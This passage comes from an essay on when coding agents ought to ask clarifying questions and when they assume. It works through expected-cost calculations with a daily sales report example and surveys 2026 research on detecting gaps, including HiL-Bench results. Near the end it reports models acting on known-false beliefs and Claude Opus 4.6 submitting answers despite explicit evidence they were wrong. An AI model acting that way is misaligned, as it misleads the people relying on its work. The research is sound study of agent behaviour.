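The explanations leave open whether a model that does not mention a gap has missed it or has detected it and carried on. If models cannot detect gaps, they should do badly even when asked directly what is missing, and rewarding them for asking questions should produce more questions but not better ones. If they can detect gaps but habitually do not mention them, they should name the gaps when asked, and changing their instructions or rewards should solve much of the problem.

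*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives a reason to expect that models fill some gaps because they can't detect them. A model can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing, so the model can assume a likely value without noticing that it needed to ask. Wen and colleagues found that research agents struggled to recognize when a question lacked important details. But even the agents that did recognize a gap often continued without asking, which looks more like habit than inability.

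*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) put the same questions to models in two ways. The models could tell to some extent whether a question was ambiguous when asked to judge that, but they rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked only to answer the question, and even less when the prompt supplied context. The experiment did not involve code, but the finding may matter for coding agents because they nearly always have context. Jiang and colleagues' warning to models about incomplete problem reports also suggests a habit rather than an inability, since all three models handled the unmentioned `ValueError` once told to look beyond the report.

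*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked for signs of missing information inside six open models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. A classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems could pick out problems with missing information in another set, scoring 0.77 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence from conversations was weaker, because classifiers that used only the text were equally good at telling when the user had said enough. Even if researchers can extract a signal from a model's activity, the model may not use it when writing a reply.

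Both problems probably occur. When Jahan and Wang asked a model to list its assumptions, it included some of its wrong assumptions and left out others, although the limit on the list's length may explain some omissions. If the shop's manager asked a model to list its assumptions about the sales report, it would probably include when a day begins, because the word "day" is in the request, but it would be less likely to include refunds, which the request doesn't mention.

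## When an assumption is safe to make

A coding agent that asked about every gap would be tiresome to use. The manager's request leaves open when a day begins, whether refunds count, what to show for a day without orders and how to sort the result. Settling all of that first would take the manager longer than reading the report. So some assumptions are worth making even though they may be wrong. Call an assumption safe if making it costs less, on average, than asking:

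chance of being wrong × loss if wrong < cost of asking

An assumption is safe to make when the expected loss, which is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the time needed to fix the error, is less than the time needed to ask. Suppose there is a 30% chance that UTC days are wrong for the shop, and a clarifying question would take five minutes of the manager's time. If the manager would spot the error in the first report and the fix would take ten minutes, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, so the agent should assume. Now suppose the code and the chance of error are the same, but nobody notices until the figures are in the quarterly report, and correcting them takes three working days, or 1,440 minutes. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 1,440 = 432 minutes, so the agent should ask.

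If a mistake would take ten minutes to fix, asking a question first saves time on average only when the chance of error is above 50%. If the fix would take three days, the threshold falls to 0.35%, so an agent that is 99% sure should still ask. Whether an assumption is safe therefore depends on how long a mistake would take to fix as well as how likely it is. An agent that assumes UTC days for the quarterly report has taken a bad risk even if it turns out to be right.

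The comparison assumes the manager's answer is right, but a manager who has never heard of UTC may choose wrongly. If a 5% chance of error remained after the answer, asking would take an average of 5 + 0.05 × 1,440 = 77 minutes, still far below 432. If the manager spends the five minutes but the bookkeeper spends the three days, an agent that counts only the manager's time will ask too seldom. Averages also work best for small losses that recur. A shop can absorb many ten-minute fixes but may not survive one mistake that destroys its records, even if the average loss looks acceptable.

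### What changes the loss

The expected loss depends heavily on when somebody finds the mistake. Suppose the manager's review catches nine errors in ten, each of which loses ten minutes, and the tenth reaches the quarterly report. The expected loss is then 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,440), or about 46 minutes. To bring it below five minutes, the review would have to catch more than 99.5% of such errors. It is unlikely to catch the daily-sales error that reliably, because the grand total is right.

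It also matters whether anyone can undo the mistake. If the function calculates its report from the stored orders, a programmer can correct the code and run it again for every past day. If a version saved only the daily totals and deleted the order times, nobody could recover the right figures. An agent can often limit the damage without asking anybody by keeping the original data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar example. A user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead, so the user can get them back.

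Sometimes the agent can avoid the choice. A sales report with one column for New York days and another for UTC days is correct whichever the manager wanted, but the table is wider and the manager has to work out which column to read.

Stating the assumption doesn't make an error less likely, but it makes it more likely that someone will catch the error early. With the line "days run from midnight to midnight UTC" above the report, the manager can object if that is the wrong definition. How much this helps depends on whether the manager reads and understands the line.

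### Looking for the answer first

If the missing information may be recoverable, the agent can look for it instead of assuming or asking. Suppose a search of the repository counts as one minute of the manager's time, and asking takes five. Searching first and asking only if the search fails then takes less time on average than asking straight away, provided the search has more than a 20% chance of success, because one minute is 20% of five. A weekly report that already converts its orders to New York time would make such a search worthwhile.

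The idea of calculating whether to act or ask goes back at least to 1999, when the computer scientist Eric Horvitz recommended using decision theory to decide. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends the calculation to agents that can also search. Its opening example happens to be the problem of the daily-sales function. A coding agent writing a daily sales report asks its user which time zone to count the days in, while another agent asks the same person whether shoppers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

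Their model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of work that does not depend on the missing answer. The person is available in any period with probability *a*, and answers at most one question in it. An agent can keep searching while its question waits, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. There are four costs:

- *w* for each period in which the task is unfinished
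- *c* for each search
- *κ* for each question sent, because it interrupts the person
- *η* for each answer, because it takes the person's time

The agent does not know whether the records contain the answer. Let *p* be the chance that they do, and *α* the chance that one search finds an answer that is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

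The denominator is the probability that *k* searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they all missed it. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, 8% after three, 4% after four and 2% after five. Each failure makes it more likely that the agent is looking for something nobody wrote down.

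For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best plan depends only on how many searches have failed, and that it has two thresholds. One is the number of failures after which the agent should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while its question waits. During the wait, another search is worthwhile as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the person's answering time, *η*, and an average wait of 1/*a* periods at a cost of *w* each. If w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, success saves 3 and a search costs 0.1, so a search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in 30. The agent should therefore stop after its fifth failure.

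When to ask depends on how disruptive the interruption is. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. In the last case, the agent searches once more before asking than it would while waiting for a reply, because finding the answer before asking avoids the interruption.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

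One might expect a busy agent to put off its question, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. The model shows that the opposite can be right. Take an example in which one search settles whether the records contain the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, the person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1 and the other three costs are 1 each. The expected total costs are:

| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
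|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra unit of work adds 0.50 to the penalty for searching first but only 0.25 to the penalty for asking first, because an agent can do other work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching takes time away from that work. If an agent still has to write the sales report's layout, it should send its question about time zones now and work on the layout while it waits. If it lacks only the time zone, it should look at the weekly report first.

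In this example, the extra work changes the right first move only if the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. The person also has to answer in 75% of cases instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions alone is a poor measure of an agent, because the better plan here has more interruptions. When they allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

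The result holds only if the agent can withdraw its question. Some interfaces treat a question as a handover, and the agent stops looking once it has asked. There, the agent with one unit of work should search first, at a cost of 3.60, and the lower-cost plan is no longer available to the person.

### Several agents and one person

A question also delays every other agent that is waiting for the same person. It would be convenient if each agent could rate the urgency of its own question and the person simply answered the highest-rated one. Wang and colleagues prove that no such rating is always optimal, using three tasks and a person who is always available but answers one question per period:

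- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and the records have a 75% chance of containing its answer.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can supply its answer.

| Tasks waiting | Cost if the person answers A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

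With only tasks A and B waiting, the person should deal with A first because it is more urgent. Once task C joins the queue, it is better to answer B while the agent on A keeps searching, because that agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. The correct order of A and B reverses even though neither task has changed, so an agent that sees only its own task cannot rank it correctly in both cases.

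The exact solution takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks, so the paper proposes an approximation that adds the cost of each task alone to the extra cost that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, all of which met the model's assumptions, the approximation's cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible on average, and it was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of three common rules for when to ask. A trial in which language-model agents handled purchasing tasks also favoured the method.

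The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. It also assumes that the agents know *p* and *α*, or can estimate them, which is a large assumption about a real repository. The agents never guess, since a task counts as finished only when the agent has the true answer. To allow for guessing, one can replace the "cost of asking" in the original comparison with the cost of the best plan for searching and asking, including delays. If the manager is asleep and needs the report at eight, that cost is much more than five minutes. Companies already adjust for such delays. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change how readily its customer-service agents turn to a person when staff are short, according to Wang and colleagues.

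### Asking, stating and staying silent

Few users will work through such a calculation for each gap, so in practice an agent needs a default. It can ask before it writes the code, write the code and state what it assumed, or write the code and say nothing. Each default is best under some conditions. Keep the 30% chance of error, the five-minute question and the ten-minute fix for a mistake that the manager notices at once. Suppose also that the manager notices 20% of unstated mistakes at once and 90% of stated ones, and that reading the statement takes half a minute. These figures are invented, but they show how the ranking changes with the cost of a mistake that comes to light later:

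| Cost of a mistake found late | Say nothing | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 40 minutes | 10.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,440 minutes | 346.2 | 46.4 | 5.0 |

*Expected cost in minutes.*

Asking first makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to see. The agent then gets an answer before any code depends on a guess. This matters because, as Laban and colleagues found, models tend to hold on to an early guess even after the user corrects it. A question can also show the manager that there is a decision to make. Somebody who has never thought about whether a refund belongs to March or April won't specify it in the request, and may not recognize the mistake in the finished report. An agent can collect its questions and send them together so that it interrupts the manager only once.

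But a question is worth the time it takes only if the person can answer it and thinks about it. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Each question would then take time without reducing the 30% chance of error.

Stating the assumption and carrying on gives the manager a report now, which they can correct later. This works overnight, when stopping to ask would leave the job unfinished. People also often find it easier to object to a concrete result than to answer an abstract question. A manager who reads "Sales for 31 March, midnight to midnight UTC: $20" and remembers a $5 order that evening may look again.

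The weakness of this policy is that the list gets too long. Wu's short functions average about eleven lines and 3.8 assumptions. At that rate, an agent that wrote a thousand lines would have to declare about 345 assumptions, and nobody would read them. A useful statement has to leave most of them out, so the agent still needs to judge which ones could cause a serious loss. A statement also doesn't help much if the harm comes before the user reads it, as when an agent emails 4,000 customers and only then reports which mailing list it assumed.

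An agent is right to make most small choices without mentioning them. If the report lists days in the order they first appear, a manager who dislikes that can sort them in seconds. People delegate work to professionals partly to avoid hearing about every detail, and a note about sorting can distract from the line about UTC. Silence is also reasonable when an automatic check is sure to expose a wrong choice before anyone relies on the code. It is a mistake when the agent misjudges which choices are small. In the table, an agent that mistakes the 1,440-minute case for the ten-minute case saves half a minute of reading and adds 300 minutes of expected loss.

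When a person will review the code and can easily change it, a sensible default is for the agent to state the few assumptions that matter. The agent should ask first when a mistake would do serious damage and anyone is unlikely to catch it in time, even with the assumption stated.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Two of the largest developers have published documents that cover this choice. Both developers use the documents in training and warn that their models do not always behave as described.

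*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation" of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally. This includes following standards the user might not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language the project already uses. Claude should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

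That last rule depends on how ambiguous the request is, but the time a wrong guess would waste also matters. The order of the days in the report is ambiguous, but hardly worth a question. A request with a 95% likely reading is not very ambiguous, but if the other 5% would waste three days of work, the expected loss is 72 minutes and the agent should ask. A model that followed the rule's wording strictly would ask in the first case and not in the second. The constitution's preference for judgement leaves room to do better. It also treats excessive caution as a real problem, which supports not asking about the order of the days.

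OpenAI's document comes closer to the comparison. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It should avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. When it acts in the world and the user's goals are unclear, it should be cautious, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". That is nearly the left side of the inequality, but it covers only losses that nobody can undo. It leaves out part of the loss from the quarterly report, because three days' work can correct the report.

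OpenAI's guidance for agents, which its *Model Release Notes* date to September 2025, requires the agent and user to share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved account. The model first lists its plan, including a budget limit of $4,000 and a guess that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether to go ahead. Because the model states its assumptions and asks for approval together, one reply from the user settles several gaps before any money is spent.

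OpenAI has since replaced that version. Its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in practice. Under the new text, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings where it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. The text also criticizes "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which is close to Anthropic's warning.

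Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what a person wants. A model that remembers the manager's New York bookkeeping can fill a gap that another model would have to ask about. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not generalize too far from such evidence or let it override the details of the request.

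The other change is to the principle that a model should limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In the 2025 version, no user or developer could override it. The new version makes it a default that a user can explicitly switch off. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports the model Claude Opus's assessment that nothing changes functionally, given what users could already do. Switching the default off removes one of the safeguards that limit the harm from a wrong assumption.

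## Whether a model can know an assumption is safe without asking

An assumption is safe if its expected loss is smaller than the cost of asking, but nobody tells an agent how likely a mistake is or how much time it would waste. The agent has to estimate both from the request, the repository and its training. A sceptic can argue that this is often impossible, because to know that an assumption is safe, a model must:

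1. notice that it is making an assumption;
2. judge how likely the assumption is to be wrong; and
3. judge what a mistake would cost.

Each step may depend on facts the model does not have. If so, the model cannot know the assumption is safe and should ask.

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a function to set up a document search engine for an existing project. The researchers gave it all the code that the function depends on. The project puts each user's query into a fixed template before converting it into numbers for the search, so the stored passages have to go through the same template. The function also had to register its language model with a shared router, where other parts of the program look for it. No document states either rule. The agent's function ran without errors but failed every test. The agent never looked for information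 about either rule, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed a gap. The query template was in the repository, so a reader who wondered about it could have inferred the first rule.

### Two firms with the same repository

Even an agent that notices that information is missing may be unable to find it. Suppose a shop and a bar run the same open-source sales program without changes, and both managers ask a coding agent for "total sales per business day". The shop's business day ends at midnight, but the bar's ends at 4 a.m., when the staff count the takings. Neither firm has recorded this anywhere the agent can look.

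The agent sees the same information at both firms, so if it uses the same method to turn that information into code, it writes the same program. If that program ends the day at midnight, it is wrong for the bar, and if it ends the day at 4 a.m., it is wrong for the shop. The agent could avoid choosing by reporting both versions, but only if it had considered that the day might end at 4 a.m.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent picks midnight with probability q, it is right for the shop with probability q and for the bar with probability 1 − q. Averaged over the two firms, it is right half the time whatever q is.

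A more capable model would face the same difficulty, because it would still receive the same E. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, express this by splitting a model's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = specification + epistemic + residual

Learning what the user intends removes the specification part, and improving the model removes the epistemic part. The residual part is chance, which remains even with a perfect model and a known intention.

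Suppose half the firms that send this request close their day at midnight and half at 4 a.m., but the model gives midnight a probability of 80% and 4 a.m. 20%. Under a standard scoring rule, the model's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the right answer. That is 0.32 bits for a midnight firm and 2.32 bits for a 4 a.m. firm, an average of 1.32. A perfect model would give each hour 50% and still lose 1 bit every time. Better training can remove the 0.32-bit difference, but removing the remaining 1 bit requires the manager's answer or a record of it, which would reduce the loss to zero.

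In practice, estimating the specification part requires a list of what the user might have meant. If the model doesn't generate 4 a.m. as a possibility, the list will omit it and the model will estimate that there is little to ask about.

### Safe without being certain

The two firms show that the agent cannot know its assumption is true, but it may still know that the assumption is safe. Suppose 99 in 100 firms with this repository and this request end their day at midnight, and a mistake would take ten minutes to fix. The expected loss is 0.1 minutes, so the agent should choose midnight without asking. The bar will get a wrong report, but the decision will still have been reasonable.

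The agent doesn't need exact figures. If it has good reason to think that the chance of error is at most 5% and the loss from an error is at most an hour, its expected loss from not asking is at most three minutes, which is less than a five-minute question would take.

Firms with different habits also tend to have different evidence of them in their repositories. The bar's repository might contain sample orders from 2 a.m., or a scheduled job that closes the tills at 4:15. The argument from identical evidence therefore applies only to what the agent still doesn't know after it has looked.

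The agent may not know how much time a mistake would waste, just as it may not know the closing hour. One manager only glances at the report, and an error would take ten minutes to fix. Another copies the figures into a tax return, where correcting them would take 1,440 minutes. Both send the same request. If 5% of managers are like the second one, a mistake wastes 81.5 minutes on average, and with a 30% chance of error the expected loss is about 24 minutes. The agent should then ask every manager. Proceeding on an assumption would be safe only if fewer than about one manager in 215 used the report for taxes. An agent can therefore allow for this uncertainty without knowing which manager it is working for, but doing so will often lead it to ask.

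Conventions are also weakest in unusual systems, where the agent most needs help. Karpathy reports that they misled the agents in nanochat even though the agents could have read his custom routine. In other systems, the agent may see nothing unusual. In C programs, for example, a zero byte usually marks the end of a piece of text, and both people and models rely on this when they read unfamiliar code. But Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* that familiar library functions such as `strncpy` and `readlink` break the usual conventions for handling text.

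### Correctness when part of the program is missing

Liu and colleagues argue that a conclusion about part of a program is correct only relative to assumptions about the rest. In one of their examples, a short C function saves the address of the numbers accessed through field `a` of a record, overwrites the record with zeros, and returns the first of those numbers. If the record itself contains the numbers, the function always returns zero. If `a` holds only the address of numbers stored elsewhere, the function erases the address in the record but leaves the numbers unchanged, so it may return something else. The record's definition would show which case applies, but it is in another file.

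The paper calls a code fragment together with the missing code a "completion", and it calls the set of completions someone treats as possible a "completion model". Under a given completion model, "this function always returns zero" is correct if it holds in every completion, while "this function has a bug" is correct if the bug occurs in at least one.

Two people can therefore reason without error and still disagree. Somebody reported a bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because one of its functions writes a character to memory without checking for space. A program that reserves room for one character and calls the function twice will overflow that space. The developers rejected the report because curl's own code is supposed to check for space before it calls the function. Likewise, the repository leaves out part of the system, including the staff's habits, and the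 shop and the bar are two ways to fill in what is missing. But the bar's manager has only one of these systems, and a program that is correct for the shop gives the bar wrong figures.

Liu and colleagues tested how much missing context matters, using 27 bug claims that developers or tests had shown to be false. They asked GPT-5.4 to build a complete program in which each bug occurred. It succeeded for 11 claims by relying on assumptions that did not hold in the real system. When the researchers added the relevant facts to the prompt, it succeeded for none. However, they chose those facts knowing why each claim was false, whereas a working agent would have to discover which facts it needed. Reading more files helps, but in a large system there are usually still parts the agent has not seen.

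### Lucky guesses and reliable ones

Suppose two agents write the daily report for the New York shop, and both use New York time. One read the shop's weekly report and followed its example. The other uses New York time in every report it writes. Their code is identical and passes the same tests, but only the agent that read the weekly report had a good reason for its choice.

A guess is reliable if the method behind it would usually be right in cases that look the same to the agent, and lucky if it is right even though the method would often be wrong. To tell them apart, one can change the evidence, for example by editing a copy of the repository so that the weekly report uses Chicago time. The agent that reads the report should then switch to Chicago time, while the one that doesn't will keep using New York time. Success rates over many tasks can also separate the two if the tasks include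 enough unusual systems.

The reliability of a guess depends on which cases one counts. Midnight might be the right closing hour for 97% of all businesses but only 40% of bars. An agent that finds a table of cocktails in the repository should use the figure for bars. An agent working with the unmodified sales program has no such clue, so its best estimate is 97%, even though midnight is wrong for this bar.

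### Asking the model several times

A model that is unsure what a request means might write a different program each time. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this idea to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question:

1. The model writes some test inputs, and the system makes more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
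3. The system runs every program on the inputs. If the outputs are identical, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If the outputs differ, the system groups the programs by output and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what is unclear and writes questions for the user.

Given the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the model would ask which order the user wants. When ten people answered the model's questions, GPT-4's score on one set of exercises rose from 71% to 81%. The participants could see the tests' expected results as they answered, so their answers may have been more precise than a typical user's.

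The method fails when every program contains the same assumption. A model asked ten times for the daily-sales function might use the database's UTC dates every time. All ten programs would then give the same totals, and ClarifyGPT would treat the manager's request as clear. If the model uses UTC days in 99% of its attempts, ten programs will all use them about 90% of the time. The method measures how much the model's guesses vary, but what managers want may vary far more. Even if one program used New York time, its totals would differ only if the test inputs included evening orders, and the model might not include any.

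*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* calls it "detrimental semantic collapse" when a model keeps producing the same wrong interpretation. One exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests required the largest whole number. This collapse affected about 3% of tasks in HumanEval, 11% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, although the last figure may include ordinary mistakes on hard problems. On versions of MBPP with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the rate could exceed 50%.

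Taking more samples does not solve this. To be confident at level 1 − δ that at most a share ε of further attempts would differ, one needs k matching programs, where

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

With δ and ε both at 5%, k is 59. But 59 matching programs only help predict what the model will write next. They aren't evidence of what the manager wants, because they would match just as well if the manager wanted something else.

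Models that reason at length before answering may be harder to check in this way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics set, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, which roughly cancelled the effect on majority voting. Althoubi did not test code.

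Disagreement between programs is still useful evidence that a requirement is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made code less consistent, both between attempts by one model and between different models. But programs can also differ because one has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried ClarifyGPT's method with GPT-5.5, and only about 20% of the questions it asked were necessary by the benchmark's criteria.

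Their own method starts with a possible question, such as when the day ends, and two plausible answers. The model writes three programs for each answer, and the system keeps the question only if the two groups of programs give different results. This could reveal the choice between UTC and New York time even if the model always chose UTC by default, but the model still has to generate the question.

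### Doubt about the user and doubt about the answer

Sampling doesn't distinguish between two kinds of doubt. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) calls doubt about what the user wants "specification uncertainty" and doubt about what the model predicts "model uncertainty". A model can be sure of using UTC days without knowing what the manager wants. It can also be unsure how to convert a date when the manager has specified everything, in which case asking the manager would be pointless.

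Suri and colleagues argue that any method based on how much a model's responses vary mixes the two, because the result depends on the model's own abilities. They instead use the definitions of the agent's tools to find which values are missing. A tool for phone calls, for example, needs a contact and a number. If a user says "call Alex from work" and the address book has two people called Alex but only one work number, the agent has nothing to ask. If the user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, the request doesn't specify which to use, and the method gives each a probability of 1/2, however confident the language model is.

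A reporting tool with a required setting for the end of the day would expose the difference between the shop and the bar. But somebody has to notice that firms differ before they can create the setting. An agent writing ordinary code can call `.date()` without having to fill in a field that would reveal the choice. Assigning equal probabilities also ignores conventions. With 24 possible closing hours, midnight would get only about 4%, and the agent might ask a question that hardly any shop needs.

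### What programmers know but don't write down

Some of what an agent needs may be missing from the repository because nobody can easily put it into words. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents are secondary. He wrote that people who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it, and see how to change it when the world changes. He thought nobody could write this knowledge down in full, because it depends on recognizing similarities between situations, much as people recognize faces and tunes without being able to state the rules they use.

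His main example is a compiler. Group B wanted to extend a compiler that group A had written, and received the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from A. In several major cases, B proposed additions that would have ruined the design, although the compiler already had suitable facilities, which the documentation discussed at length. Members of A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

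The example supports a weaker claim than Naur's. The documents did describe the facilities that B overlooked, so B's difficulty was recognizing when to use them. The agent that missed the search template failed in a similar way. The bar's closing hour is a simpler case, because nobody has written the one sentence that would convey it.

Naur claimed that a program's theory cannot be expressed. Miller calls this the "incommunicability thesis" and notes that it has received less praise than the rest of Naur's account. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) sets out the opposite view, that good prose can convey a program's theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory must exist outside people's minds, mainly in code, because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next. The agents' lack of memory is a reason to want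 a written theory, but it doesn't prove that one is possible.

*PRAXIS* provides better evidence. Jiang and colleagues had an agent practise by rewriting existing functions, comparing the results with the originals and taking notes on the differences. With these notes, the agent's success rate was 16.7% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method's. An agent can therefore learn some unwritten rules from how code behaves, but only if existing code follows them.

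A human programmer who joined the bar this morning and saw only the repository and the request might well choose midnight too. The argument from identical evidence applies to people as much as to models, and the members of group B were motivated professionals.

The colleague soon has more information than the model. They see customers ordering at 1 a.m., hear the bookkeeper complain about the first report, and remember the complaint when they write the next one. They can also ask a question in passing, which takes less of the manager's time. Naur thought a new programmer could acquire the theory only by working closely with people who already had it.

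An agent that starts every task from scratch has none of these advantages. One that keeps notes and can read the staff's messages has some of them. Naur would have denied that it had the theory of the program, which he called "inextricably bound to human beings". But to get the bar's report right, the agent needs only a note that the bar's day ends at 4 a.m.

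## How well models notice gaps and ask about them

Researchers can test whether a model notices missing information by removing some instructions from a fully specified task and letting the model ask questions. They then count how many of the gaps it asks about and how many of its questions are useful. In studies from 2026, the share of gaps that models ask about ranges from under 15% to over 85%, largely because some gaps are much easier to see than others.

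### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench, from the data company Scale AI, has gaps that an agent mostly discovers only after it starts working. Trinh and colleagues planted 1,131 gaps in 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, with three to five in each task. The daily sales report has a gap like this. Nothing in the manager's request hints at time zones, so the question arises only when an agent opens the database and sees that the times are in UTC.

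To check that finding the gaps depends on exploring the databases, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. The model asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request.

Agents ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of a human. The model compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can fill at most one gap.

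The benchmark's main score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

- precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked
- recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. An agent that asks one good question and then stops has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%, so its Ask-F1 is also low, at 33%.

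The table shows how four models performed when they had all the missing information from the start and when they had to ask for it. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
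| Gemini 3.1 Pro | database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
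| GPT-5.3-Codex | software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Models had more difficulty asking about gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fall back on a common pattern, while a gap in an unfamiliar database is easier to recognize.

The paper's leaderboard also includes two later models, only one of which was much better at asking than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 asked about 55% of the gaps in the software tasks and 52% in the database tasks, roughly twice GPT-5.4's share. It also solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 asked about as well as Opus 4.6.

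### How the models failed

Another language model sorted more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by what had gone wrong. The GPT models asked the fewest questions, between one and two per task, and usually failed because they reasoned from a false belief. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column called `economic_resilience` did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent stable economic conditions. Giving these models the tool for asking questions barely changed how they failed, since they seldom noticed anything to ask about.

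Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them targeted a gap. Without the tool, it often stalled before running the query that mattered. With the tool, it went ahead with a query more often, and more of its failures came from running the wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as any other model. It was the only model that sometimes wrote that a task was impossible, but it could still submit an answer afterwards. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% (nine of 20) of the database failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. They conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty without acting on it. However, Claude had no tool for asking questions in those attempts. When it had one, the figure was eight of 20, which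 is better evidence for the conclusion because Claude could have asked, but the sample is still very small.

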